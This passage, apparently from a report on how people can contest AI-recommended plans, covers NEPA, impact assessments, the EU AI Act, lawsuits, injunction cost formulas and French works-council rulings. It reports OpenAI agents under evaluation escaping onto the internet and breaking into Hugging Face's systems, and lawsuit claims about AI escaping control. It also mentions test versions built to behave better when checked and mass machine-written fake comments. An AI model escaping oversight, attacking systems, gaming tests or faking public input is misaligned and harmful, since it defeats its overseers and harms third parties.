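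Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard, modified it or created a new one. The libertarian Cato Institute's essay *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled for a challenger in a NEPA case. Challengers had won in the lower courts, so any real change would appear there.

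### What the lower courts have done since

By March 13, 2026, only three courts had cancelled an agency's action under NEPA since the ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026). Environmental groups won challenges to two logging projects in grizzly bear habitat. The US Forest Service had not established exactly where dozens of miles of new road would run before concluding that the logging would not significantly affect the bears. Judges who hesitate to question an agency's method will still act when the agency has left out a basic fact.

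WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a law firm's review of dozens of later decisions, found that agencies had won more than 80% of them. In one exception, a federal court in Washington State rejected a Forest Service study partly because its maps and plans were too vague for meaningful public comment. In Alaska, another court found that the Forest Service had defined a project's purpose so narrowly that no reasonable alternative could satisfy it.

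Even a successful objector may not stop the project. WilmerHale reports that courts have tended to send a deficient study back to the agency for correction but leave the approval in force, particularly when the error was limited and cancelling the approval would have had severe consequences. The firm advises developers that starting construction can strengthen their case for keeping the approval. Companies therefore have a reason to begin work quickly, and an objector who waits for the judgment may win only a corrected study after the project is finished.

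O'Connor and colleagues describe decisions that also apply the deference rule to environmental assessments, which are smaller studies. In one, an appeals court thought agencies deserved even more deference because these documents are meant to be short. The SPEED Act, which the House of Representatives passed in December 2025, would write the rule into the statute and give judges 180 days to decide such cases. Bloomberg Government reported that, as of March 2026, the bill had not moved forward in the Senate committee.

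These figures cover only disputes that reached a judgment. They omit projects that an agency or company changed after reading the comments, and such changes may be the procedure's main effect. They also omit people who never sued because they expected to lose. The threat of a NEPA lawsuit has become weaker, but it is harder to tell how much less willing agencies are to listen.

### Algorithmic impact assessment

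In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre then part of New York University, adapted environmental review for algorithms. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed that a public agency assess an automated decision system before committing to use it. They accepted that environmental review had not solved environmental problems, but credited the process with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values.

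The agency would first publish its own definition of an automated decision system, since that definition determines which software it has to disclose. It would then describe each system's purpose, reach and timetable, assess the likely harm to affected communities, and propose a way for outside researchers to examine the system. The public could comment on all of this. A challenge period would follow, in which affected people or communities could contest an inadequate assessment or a harmful use that the agency had failed to correct. The agency would have to keep renewing the assessment as long as it used the system.

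Timing is central to the proposal because once a city has signed a contract, it has money and reputation at stake, and the supplier has a legal claim to payment. Some systems avoid the usual purchasing process. Reisman and colleagues cite New Orleans, where the company Palantir gave the police an analysis platform for free, making it less visible to the city council. After the arrangement became public, the mayor's office declined to renew it. The proposal therefore covers donated systems as well as purchased ones.

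Trade secrecy can be an obstacle to this sort of notice. A supplier may refuse to let an agency disclose how its software works, and an operator may treat the plan itself as confidential. NEPA makes impact statements public under the terms of the Freedom of Information Act, which also exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. But residents need little of what a company would normally want to protect in order to object to an AI-recommended plan. The planning system's code would add almost nothing to their case against Plan A. They can prepare a good objection if they know how many lorries will come, at what hours and by which streets, and they will see all of that for themselves once the lorries start.

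Cost is the difficult item to disclose. The residents need the figures to know that avoiding their district would cost only €900,000 a year, but the freight company can argue that its rivals would learn from published figures. A regulator could check the full accounts in confidence and publish only the difference in cost between Plans A and B. That would reveal much less about the business and still answer the residents' main question.

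Most later criticism concerns what happens when companies assess themselves. Andrew Selbst, a law professor, argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that companies will inevitably have discretion in practice over the assessment, because only they have the necessary information and expertise. Fear of liability and the pursuit of profit will influence how they use that discretion. A company that records a serious risk, for example, creates evidence against itself. Selbst therefore doubts that assessments will prevent much harm in the short term, but still supports them because even imperfect documents can teach regulators how companies make decisions and may gradually change professional habits. This is a sensible reason for a government to require assessments, though it offers little to residents harmed in the meantime.

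*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues, distinguishes harms, which people experience, from impacts, the measures an assessment uses to represent those harms. An organisation choosing the measures may prefer ones that are easy to calculate, even if they have little to do with what people experience. Suppose the freight company reports the average noise level between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Its 400 lorries would pass at an average of one every 72 seconds, and the average noise level could stay below a legal limit even if individual lorries repeatedly woke people up. A count of awakenings would be closer to the harm. Metcalf and colleagues want affected communities to help choose the measures, which requires involving them before the assessor starts collecting data.

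Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar, returns to environmental law in *Beyond the Individual* (2021). She separates harm to individuals and harm to groups from societal harm, which damages interests that everyone shares, such as democracy or the rule of law. Rules that wait for an injured person to complain deal poorly with societal harm. Environmental law has faced the same difficulty with polluted air. Smuha recommends that the EU borrow three of its methods for AI:

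- mandatory impact assessments on which the public can comment
- independent monitoring of AI's effects on society, with published results
- rights to information, participation and access to a court that do not depend on proof of individual harm

The last of these would help most with the three extra heart attacks, since the residents would not have to identify the victims. The comparison with pollution is limited because environmental agencies have decades of measurements and agreed thresholds for many pollutants, while no instrument measures damage to the rule of law. But noise, traffic and river temperature are ordinary environmental effects that assessors already know how to measure. For a plan like the freight company's, the obstacle is usually that no law requires an assessment.

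### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

*Article 27* of the EU's AI Act, published online by the European Commission, requires certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they deploy a high-risk AI system. High-risk systems here are those intended for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruiting or dismissing workers, grading students and deciding on welfare benefits.

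The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where a private company might provide a public service. Critical infrastructure is an exception, which the law firm Freshfields says covers safety components in the management of road traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity and critical digital infrastructure.

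The assessment has six parts:

1. the process in which the organisation will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
4. the specific risks of harm to them
5. the arrangements for human oversight
6. what the organisation will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

The organisation sends its results to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. Public authorities must generally also put a summary in an EU database. The duty applies to the first use of a system. After that, the organisation must update the assessment if it considers that any part has changed.

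Article 27 does not require the organisation to consult the people it has identified. Recital 96 says only that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate. The European Parliament's 2023 version would have required all but the smaller organisations to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible and to allow six weeks for replies, but the final Act dropped that passage. The Act kept the written study from environmental review without the public comment, so affected people may learn of an assessment only after the organisation has finished it, if at all.

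### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. For the uses in Annex III, the amendment delayed Article 27 from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, along with most other duties for high-risk systems. The EU justified the delay by citing late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

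If a supplier put a system on the market before the new date, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only after its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so an insurer that buys one in 2028 would apparently not have to carry out an assessment. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design has not changed.

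The Omnibus also changed how Article 27 relates to data protection impact assessments, the studies that European privacy law requires before risky uses of personal data. If such a study already meets one of Article 27's obligations, the organisation may refer to it or copy the relevant parts into the new assessment. The EU's AI Office is to supply a questionnaire that allows for this. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, welcomes that Article 27 survived pressure to weaken or remove it, but worries that organisations could use cross-references as a shortcut and narrow the assessment to data protection.

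Under Article 27, an organisation may rely on its data protection study only where that study already meets the obligation. This gives some protection to people whose data the system never used, because a study of personal data will rarely cover harm to them. But they have no right to comment under the article, so if an organisation leaves that harm out, the regulator would have to find the omission by reading the questionnaire.

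### The freight plan under these procedures

Suppose the freight company operates in a country with a law like NEPA, and its new warehouse needs a national agency's permit to draw water from the river. The agency would have to consider how the pumping affects the water and fish, including fish far downstream. Rules for cross-border assessment would determine whether the neighbouring state could take part.

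The study is much less certain to cover the 400 lorries. *Public Citizen* also held that an agency writing safety rules for Mexican lorries did not have to study the pollution they would cause, because the agency had no power to keep them out of the country. An agency that licenses water pipes has no power over delivery routes either. The residents could reply that the lorries are part of running the warehouse, but after *Seven County* a judge would probably accept the agency's decision to leave them out of the study.

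The company could improve its chances by applying for the warehouse first and announcing the night routes a year later. American courts forbid agencies to split one project into pieces so that each looks harmless, which is called segmentation. Kranz and Perls think the new ruling may make it harder to tell segmentation from a truly separate project. The AI system ranked the depot, the lorries and the warehouse together as a single plan with a single cost. The residents could use this as good evidence that all three belong to one project, but they would first have to obtain the document.

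The depot closure falls almost entirely outside the environmental study. The Supreme Court held in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983) that NEPA covers effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment, and the loss of 180 jobs is not such an effect.

If the study did include the lorries, the agency would have to consider alternatives, and an AI planning system makes that easier. The freight company already has Plans B to E, with prices, which weakens the objection agencies often make that developing other options takes too much work. Residents and the agency could still dispute the purpose used to compare the plans. If the purpose is to serve the customers at the lowest cost, only Plan A fits, because the solver chose it for costing the least. If the purpose is simply to serve the customers, all five plans qualify, and the agency has to weigh the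 €900,000 saving against the sleep of 12,000 people. The Alaskan judgment suggests that a court may intervene when an agency adopts the narrower purpose, and residents should raise the point as early as scoping.

Delay would give the residents bargaining power whatever the study found. Two more years on the present network would cost the company €10 million, enough to pay for the motorway detour for 11 years. The company would therefore have good reason to choose Plan B from the start if that avoided a full study. This also supports the Supreme Court's complaint, because opponents with a weak case could threaten the company with the same loss.

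This leverage disappears if the plan needs no permit. The company might lease an existing warehouse, cool it with mains water and send its lorries along public roads that are open to heavy vehicles at night. The lorries could still ruin the residents' sleep, but no agency would have to approve the plan. The AI Now proposal would not help the residents, because it covers public agencies and the freight company is private.

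Article 27 would not help the residents either. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the legal definition of an AI system includes software that produces recommendations, so the planner is an AI system under the Act. But the assessment duty does not apply, because the company does not provide a public service and planning a freight network is not among the high-risk uses. The Omnibus clarifies that systems used solely for performance optimisation or service efficiency, outside safety matters, are not safety components. They do count as safety components if their failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, but the residents' trouble comes from a planning system that works as intended.

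Public ownership alone would not change this. Boston's school timetable came from a public body, but timetabling is not among the educational uses in Annex III, which include admissions, grading and detecting cheating in exams. An assessment of the software might also have come too early to be useful, because no parent could have known that a child's school would start at 7:15 until the algorithm had produced a timetable. Both the AI Now proposal and Article 27 require an assessment before a system's first use, but people usually object to a particular plan it produces later.

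A law could instead require an assessment of any plan with sufficiently large consequences, whether or not it needs a permit or involves software. It might apply when a company intends to add more than 100 heavy vehicles a night to a residential road. The company would publish the route, the expected noise and the alternatives it had considered, accept comments for eight weeks and answer them. Eight weeks on the old network would cost the freight company about €770,000, less than a year of the motorway detour would cost. Companies could evade the rule by adding 99 lorries at a time, so the law would have to count related changes together. It would also subject many ordinary business decisions to a public procedure, which is a reason to set the threshold high and the time limit short. The company could still adopt Plan A after reading every comment and publishing a careful reply.

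## Complaints, lawsuits and court orders to stop a plan

Suppose the freight company has read the comments, published its replies and adopted Plan A. An objector now needs help from a body with authority over the company, and the cheapest option is to complain to a regulator.

### Complaints under the EU AI Act

Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision and handle it under its own complaints procedure, but Article 85 does not oblige it to investigate the particular case, decide by a deadline or give reasons for doing nothing. The complaint does not suspend anything. If the authority investigates and finds a breach, it has strong powers, including the power to order the system off the market.

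European data protection law gives complainants more rights than the AI Act does. A data protection authority must tell them within three months how their complaint is progressing, and they can take the authority to court if it fails to do so or if they dispute its decision. The AI Act contains no such right, although Article 85 leaves other legal remedies open and national law may partly fill the gap.

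The EU's AI Office accepts complaints through an online form, which the European Commission says is only for AI systems that the Office alone supervises. Complainants must identify themselves, name the country and describe the alleged infringement in detail. The Office issues a reference number, keeps the complaint confidential and tells the complainant if the matter falls outside its remit. With the complainant's consent, it may pass the complaint to a national authority, but none of these steps commits the Office to a decision.

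Article 86 gives a right to an explanation, but to far fewer people. The organisation must have made a decision about the person based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employee whom an AI system selected for dismissal would qualify. The employees of a depot that closes entirely probably would not, because the planner chose a site, not individual workers. The residents have no right to an explanation, because nobody made a decision about them.

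Some complaints legally oblige an authority to investigate. English councils must take reasonable steps to investigate a resident's complaint of noise nuisance, and must generally act if they find a nuisance. This duty would cover noise from the new warehouse but not from traffic on the road, which the law exempts.

### Evidence an outsider cannot get

Unlike a regulator, which can ignore a complaint, a court has to consider a valid claim, but the claimant must prove it. The residents can measure the noise themselves, but the company holds the forecasts, the list of rejected plans and the cost figures. American courts let claimants demand documents from the other side, a process called discovery. Claimants can do this only after filing a lawsuit, and a judge may dismiss a weak case before discovery begins. Courts in continental Europe usually allow much less discovery.

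*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in fields such as hiring, housing and welfare benefits, of which 120 had ended. Claimants succeeded in 101 of the 109 ended cases where they had at least partial access to evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they had no access. Success included court victories, regulators' findings and settlements of at least $50,000. Receiving an explanation made no visible difference, and the four claimants who received a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

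Stewart acknowledges that these figures cannot establish that access causes success. Lawyers turn away cases they cannot prove, and a strong case may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. The method is also weak because Stewart classified every case alone and counted borderline claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. A claimant with a clear case could therefore count as having access almost by definition.

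Evidence is also useless without a law that supports the claim. Six cases against online platforms failed despite what Stewart classes as full access. Stewart blames Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. However, the Supreme Court decided one of the six, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), on a different ground.

Stewart proposes evidentiary rights that would let people test a system before they sue. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could ask for access to a test version of the model, submit up to 50 altered inputs and see how the result changed. In Stewart's example, hiring software gives a 58-year-old applicant a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. Because she would now pass, she would be entitled to an appeal, in which the employer would have to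 justify the difference. A shift of more than 15 percentile points would also be enough, even if it did not change the outcome. The company would not have to reveal how the model works, but it might program the test version to behave better than the real one, as some carmakers programmed cars to pollute less during emissions tests. Stewart therefore wants regulators to make unannounced checks.

Stewart designed these rights for decisions about individuals, but the residents could use a version of them. They could add a constraint, such as no lorries in the district between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., and the planner would return Plan B at €50.9 million. This would tell them how much quiet nights would cost without their seeing any code or contracts. If an applicant's score jumps when the applicant appears younger, the employer may have broken the law. But a planner is supposed to change the route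 when somebody forbids night lorries, so the new result would not be evidence of wrongdoing. The residents would still need a law that obliges the company to choose Plan B.

### The Dutch judgment against SyRI

A coalition of privacy and civil-rights groups sued the Dutch state over SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, and the trade union federation FNV joined the case. The government would not disclose the risk model, arguing that fraudsters could adapt to it, and the court counted this secrecy against the state.

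The court in The Hague considered whether the legislation behind SyRI struck a fair balance between preventing fraud and respecting the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The associations therefore did not have to prove that the model had singled out the wrong people. In February 2020 the court held that the system was too opaque for anyone to verify that balance and declared the legislation non-binding. The government did not appeal.

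This early success for associations depended on the defendant being a government. The Convention binds states, so the residents could not use Article 8 directly against a freight company. They could argue that the state had failed to protect them, but *Hatton v. United Kingdom* (2003) is a discouraging precedent. People living near Heathrow complained that night flights kept them awake, and the European Court of Human Rights held that the government had fairly balanced their sleep against the economic benefits. The Heathrow residents did win on their right to an effective remedy, because English judges had been unable to examine whether the noise was justified.

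### How operators resist

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) traced 43 disputes over AI from the original challenge to the outcome. They found 87 candidates in a database of AI incidents, two earlier studies and press reports. They kept cases in which identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when further ones revealed nothing new.

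Individuals usually acted after suffering a loss. Public-interest groups supported them or challenged harms spread over many people, while unions and employees sometimes objected before any harm had occurred. Regulators joined in when their own powers were not enough. Some challengers objected to a single output, such as a chatbot's wrong answer. Others objected to a system's design, its use in a sensitive field, the conduct of the organisation behind it or the data centres that AI requires. A dispute over one decision often grew to cover the whole system.

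Pi and colleagues identify six ways in which operators resisted.

| Response | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada called its chatbot a separate legal entity | The passenger received compensation |
| Deny or play down the harm | Arkansas officials pointed out that some people had gained hours of home care, though nearly half had lost many | The state eventually abandoned the system |
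| Restrict who may challenge, or where | Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company in New York, said an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it | A court rejected the argument |
| Defend the algorithm | Britain's prime minister called the 2020 exam-grading system "robust" | The government withdrew it |
| Keep information secret | Idaho called its formula for disability-care budgets a trade secret | The claimants won a replacement, still incomplete nine years later |
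| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon appealed against a regulator's fine | Amazon continued the disputed practice during the appeal |

In Idaho, the claimants stopped trying to show that the formula was wrong and got past the trade-secret defence by arguing that the state had denied them any fair chance to contest the cuts. The case settled in 2017, but in 2026 the state had still not fully carried out the settlement. Secrecy was also an obstacle in Peculiar, Missouri, where a data-centre developer required non-disclosure agreements that stopped elected local representatives from telling residents about the project.

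The challenges that succeeded most quickly concerned Britain's exam grades, Stanford University's allocation of COVID-19 vaccines and two chatbots. In each case, the harm was immediate, a particular organisation was clearly responsible, and it had an easy alternative. All four disputes ended within a year. Challenges to facial recognition in São Paulo's metro and to Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government stalled because most of the harm was still only expected and the demands threatened something the operator badly wanted to keep.

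The freight company's neighbours would start in the second position and move towards the first. Before the lorries arrive, the residents have only a forecast. A month later they have recordings, an obvious culprit and a cheap alternative in Plan B, but the company may already have signed contracts for the route. Pi and colleagues deliberately chose well-documented public disputes, so their sample largely leaves out people whose complaints failed quietly, and it cannot be used to estimate how often challenges succeed.

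### A lawsuit to halt frontier AI development

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on November 12, 2026. They asked a California court to stop the development of the most advanced AI models, relying on the state's unfair competition law and on warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could destroy civilisation. The case tests how far outsiders can use a court to halt a company's plan, whether or not an AI system recommended it.

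*Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want the court to forbid any AI system more capable than the companies' best on the day of filing, and to stop AI systems from independently directing research into more capable AI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. No court had ruled on these allegations by November 13.

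The nonprofits must first establish standing. Until 2004, anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the public. California's voters then restricted private lawsuits to those who have "lost money or property" because of the practice they challenge, so even a reasonable fear of catastrophe is not enough. An organisation cannot rely on its members' losses.

A decision about doctors and a health insurer gives the nonprofits a way round this. In *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc.*, Justice Evans (2023) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that an organisation can count as a loss the money or staff time it spends responding to a practice that threatens its mission. The mission must be genuine and older than the dispute, and money and time spent preparing the lawsuit do not count. The medical association estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours on the insurer's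 policy, and this was enough to send the question of standing to trial. Even a very small loss can qualify. California's voters also did not adopt the federal requirement that a ruling be likely to remedy the harm. That requirement would be a serious obstacle for anyone suing five companies to prevent a worldwide danger.

*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work. If they can document that spending, at least the longer-established groups have a plausible case for standing. They would still have to persuade a judge that the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair, and that a court should decide how capable an AI model may be. The judge would also need a workable way to measure whether a new model is "more capable", since it may be better at programming and worse at something else.

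The same rule would produce an odd result for Plan A in California. A residents' association that had spent staff time on lorry noise before suing could have standing, but a resident whose only harm was lost sleep would not. A homeowner could cite a fall in the value of the house.

State governments have brought similar cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked the judge to bar new models that lacked outside oversight. Claims Journal reports that the motion was still pending in November. It also reports that, after Florida filed the motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The timing does not prove that the motion caused the pause.

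Some objectors want to stop only part of a company's AI work. Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026) reports that parents from eight states want a court to make Google remove its Gemini AI from its education products.

A halt also affects people who had no part in choosing it. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued four AI companies, accusing them of breaking competition law by agreeing to slow development.

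### Suspension while a dispute is pending

A lawsuit can take years, so whether the plan goes ahead in the meantime often matters more than the judgment. Under some laws, an objection automatically suspends the plan. A company that loses a bid for a US federal contract and protests promptly to the Government Accountability Office, an agency of Congress, normally stops the contract for up to 100 days while the office decides. The government can override the stop for urgent reasons. In Germany, a legal challenge generally suspends an administrative decision, but not when neighbours challenge a building permit. Automatic suspension protects objectors who cannot afford a lawyer, but every unfounded objection also delays the operator.

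More often the objector must persuade a judge. (Works councils can sometimes win a suspension under labour law.) In US federal courts the usual order is a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case. *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) sets out four requirements:

1. The objector is likely to win the case.
2. Without the order, the objector is likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money paid later cannot put right.
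3. The balance of hardship between the two sides favours the objector.
4. The order is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict naval sonar exercises that might injure whales. The Supreme Court held that a possibility of irreparable harm was not enough for a preliminary injunction, and that the Navy's need to train outweighed the groups' interests in any case. The residents could probably show irreparable harm, since money can't make up for a year of lost sleep. It would be harder to show that they are likely to win the case, because the lorries may be legal.

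Federal rules also require the objector to post security, usually a bond, to compensate the other side if the order proves mistaken. A 26-week return to the old network would cost the freight company €2.5 million, and a bond of that size would end most residents' cases. Judges can set a much smaller sum, and often do for public-interest groups, but the company then bears most of the cost of a mistaken order.

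The plan continues unless it is suspended automatically or a court orders it to stop. Neither an Article 85 complaint nor a claim limited to compensation stops the plan, so the operator has little reason to resolve the case quickly.

### When a pause costs less than letting the plan run

The second and third requirements in *Winter* can be turned into a rough calculation. Let *p* be the probability that the lorries cause the harm the residents fear, *H* the harm per week if they do, *r* the share of it that nobody could undo later, and *c* the cost of the pause per week. A pause costs less than letting the plan run if

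*p × r × H > c*

Suppose broken sleep costs each of the 12,000 residents €5 a week, so that *H* is €60,000. If *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.8, the pause prevents an expected €24,000 of irreversible harm a week. A judge could make the company return to its old network, Plan E, which costs €5 million a year more than Plan A. Or the judge could ban only the night route, and the company would use the motorway under Plan B for an extra €900,000 a year.

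| | Pause the whole plan | Pause only the night route |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible harm prevented per week | €24,000 | €24,000 |
| Cost to the company per week | €96,154 | €17,308 |
| Lowest *p* that justifies the pause | None: too costly even if the harm is certain | 36% |
| Lowest *p* under Judge Posner's formula | 67% | 27% |

Over 26 weeks, the narrow order would prevent €624,000 of harm from noise at a cost of €450,000. The broad order would cost more than the noise harm it prevents. Objectors who ask a judge to stop an entire plan may therefore lose a case they could have won by asking for a narrower order.

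The last row of the table uses a formula from *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), in which Judge Richard Posner counted the defendant's costs only for the case where the defendant turns out to be right. If the residents win exactly when the harm is real, the condition becomes *p × r × H > (1 − p) × c*. The disagreement is about whether savings from an unlawful plan should count at all. If they should not, a two-in-three chance of harm justifies stopping all of Plan A.

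The length of a pause affects whether it is justified when the harm would happen all at once, but not when it would build up week by week. Keeping the depot open costs the company about €57,700 a week. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the closure is unlawful, and that breaking up the workforce would cause €4.5 million of damage that no later award could repair. The expected loss is €900,000, which by the first formula justifies a pause of about 15 weeks. If the court needs six months, the pause costs more than it saves. A court that can rule quickly should therefore suspend some plans that a slower court should allow to proceed.

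The residents have reason to exaggerate *H*, and the company to exaggerate *c*. The AI system's ranking is useful here because the company obtained the costs in it before anyone objected. But those figures overstate what a pause costs society, since some of the company's lost savings are wages that depot workers would continue to receive. The formula also leaves out reversible harm on the assumption that the company will eventually pay for it, which the residents may doubt.

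### Plans that agents carry out within hours

These procedures are designed for plans that take time to carry out. If the freight company lets AI agents act on Plan A, they could book carriers, sign the warehouse lease and send dismissal notices in one afternoon. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, for up to 14 days with one extension, but someone must first know about the plan and ask for the order. In July 2026, in one of the incidents behind the November lawsuit, OpenAI agents under evaluation got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face did not know the attack was coming, so it could not have asked a court to stop it.

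Under European law on public contracts, a public authority that has chosen a supplier for a large contract must generally wait at least ten days before signing, so that losing bidders can challenge the choice. A similar standstill would suit large AI-recommended plans, and could apply only to steps that are hard to reverse. The agents could calculate routes and negotiate prices at once, but would have to wait before signing the lease or dismissing anybody. The standstill would be useful only if the company announced the plan at the start of the ten days.

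Courts would also have to word their orders differently. If a judge forbids "Plan A", the planner may produce a new plan the next morning that sends 390 lorries down the same streets. An order that limits the number of heavy vehicles on those streets at night would cover every later plan. The company could enter the limit into the planner as a constraint, and would remain responsible if its agents broke the limit.

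### Objections written with AI

AI also makes it easier to object. A resident without a lawyer can ask a language model to find the relevant noise limit, check the company's figures and draft a complaint in the form a regulator expects. Pi and colleagues recommend complaint templates and similar tools because many affected people lack legal and technical help.

The same technology can produce objections from people who do not exist. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one student had used software to submit more than 7.7 million of them. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used GPT-2, an early language model that wrote far worse than current ones, to produce 1,001 comments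 for a federal consultation on healthcare in Idaho. They made up more than half of all comments, and people who tried to tell them from genuine ones did no better than chance.

The damage depends on what an extra objection can achieve. Where officials weigh arguments, mass-produced copies mainly waste reading time, and officials can use AI to group them and answer each distinct point once. The proposed group right to contest counts challenges towards a threshold, so challenges under false names could trigger an investigation. Automatic suspension is the most vulnerable to abuse, because an objection that took a minute to write could cost the freight company €96,154 a week, and its author could file another if the first failed.

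Regulators can require complainants to identify themselves, as the AI Office does, and courts can refuse to suspend the same plan a second time unless the objector brings new evidence. A filing fee would also discourage machine-written objections, but it would prevent the poorest residents from objecting.

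## Workers' rights to be consulted, to suspend and to agree

Workers at the freight company's depot have some advantages over its neighbours. The company deals with them every day, needs their labour until the depot closes, and in many countries must talk to their elected representatives. Labour law gives those representatives rights ranging from being told about a new AI system to withholding agreement to it. Workers can also strike for rights the law does not give them.

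Labour laws often treat the planning software and the plan separately. A few people in an office use the software, while Plan A closes a workplace. A works council, the body that employees elect to represent them within a company, may have much more say over one than the other.

### Information under the EU AI Act

The weakest right workers have is the right to be informed. Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system on them. High-risk workplace systems include those that help an employer recruit, promote or dismiss people, monitor their performance, or allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. Like Article 27, this duty takes effect on December 2, 2027. From then on, an employer that ignores it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

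An employer that informs its workers can start using the system the next day, whatever they think of it. The depot workers would probably not hear about the planning system, because it is not high-risk. If the company later used AI to decide which of the 180 workers to offer jobs elsewhere, it would probably have to tell them about that system. The Act lets countries keep or adopt laws that protect workers better, and several already require employers to do much more than inform workers.

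### Consultation in France

French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council before they introduce new technology. The council gives an opinion, which the employer may reject. *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Flichy Grangé, explains that the company may not carry out the project while the consultation lasts.

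By default the council has one month to respond, or two if it appoints an expert. The employer normally pays 80% of the expert's fee. If the council has not responded by the deadline, the law treats its silence as a negative opinion, and the company may then go ahead. The council can therefore delay a project but cannot refuse it.

Several employers introduced AI tools without this consultation, and their councils took them to court.

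| Court and date | What the company introduced | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, February 14, 2025 | Several AI applications, in what the company called a pilot | Suspension | Employees were already using the tools, so the pilot counted as a first deployment |
| Créteil, July 15, 2025 | Tools that transcribe, summarise and write text at a trade-press company | Suspension | AI is a new technology, and the tools could change how the staff worked |
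| Paris, September 2, 2025 | MedIAGen, a platform for generative AI at the broadcaster France Télévisions | Suspension | The company had never consulted the council about it, and it could change how the whole workforce worked |
| Paris, September 2, 2025 | A new version of France Télévisions' chatbot for personnel questions | No consultation needed | The council had given its opinion on the first version, and the new one did much the same job |
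| Nanterre, January 29, 2026 | Two programs to replace software that recorded employees' skills | Consultation required | All employees would use them, and the data would feed into annual appraisals |
| Paris, February 10, 2026 | Microsoft's assistant Copilot 365 | No consultation needed | It was a four-month voluntary trial with no demonstrated effect on work |
| Paris Court of Appeal, May 21, 2026 | ChatGPT and an in-house editorial assistant at a specialist media company | Suspension | The tools were new to that company, even if they were common elsewhere |

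A company can delay consultation for a long time. CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*, a commentary by another law firm, describes the first Nanterre case. The company told its council about the tools in January 2024 but refused to consult it. The council sued in June, and management opened a consultation in September. In November the council went back to court because employees were using the tools before it had given its opinion. The judge suspended the tools 13 months after the company first announced them.

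A suspension stops a company from using a tool, but the company can still study it. In the Créteil case, according to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, the council also wanted to halt the company's working groups on AI, but the judge let them continue. The Court of Appeal judgment involved a similar business and carries more weight than the other rulings, which came from lower courts in urgent or accelerated proceedings. Flichy Grangé report that the appeal judges rejected the argument that consultation was unnecessary because employees had already used AI on their own initiative.

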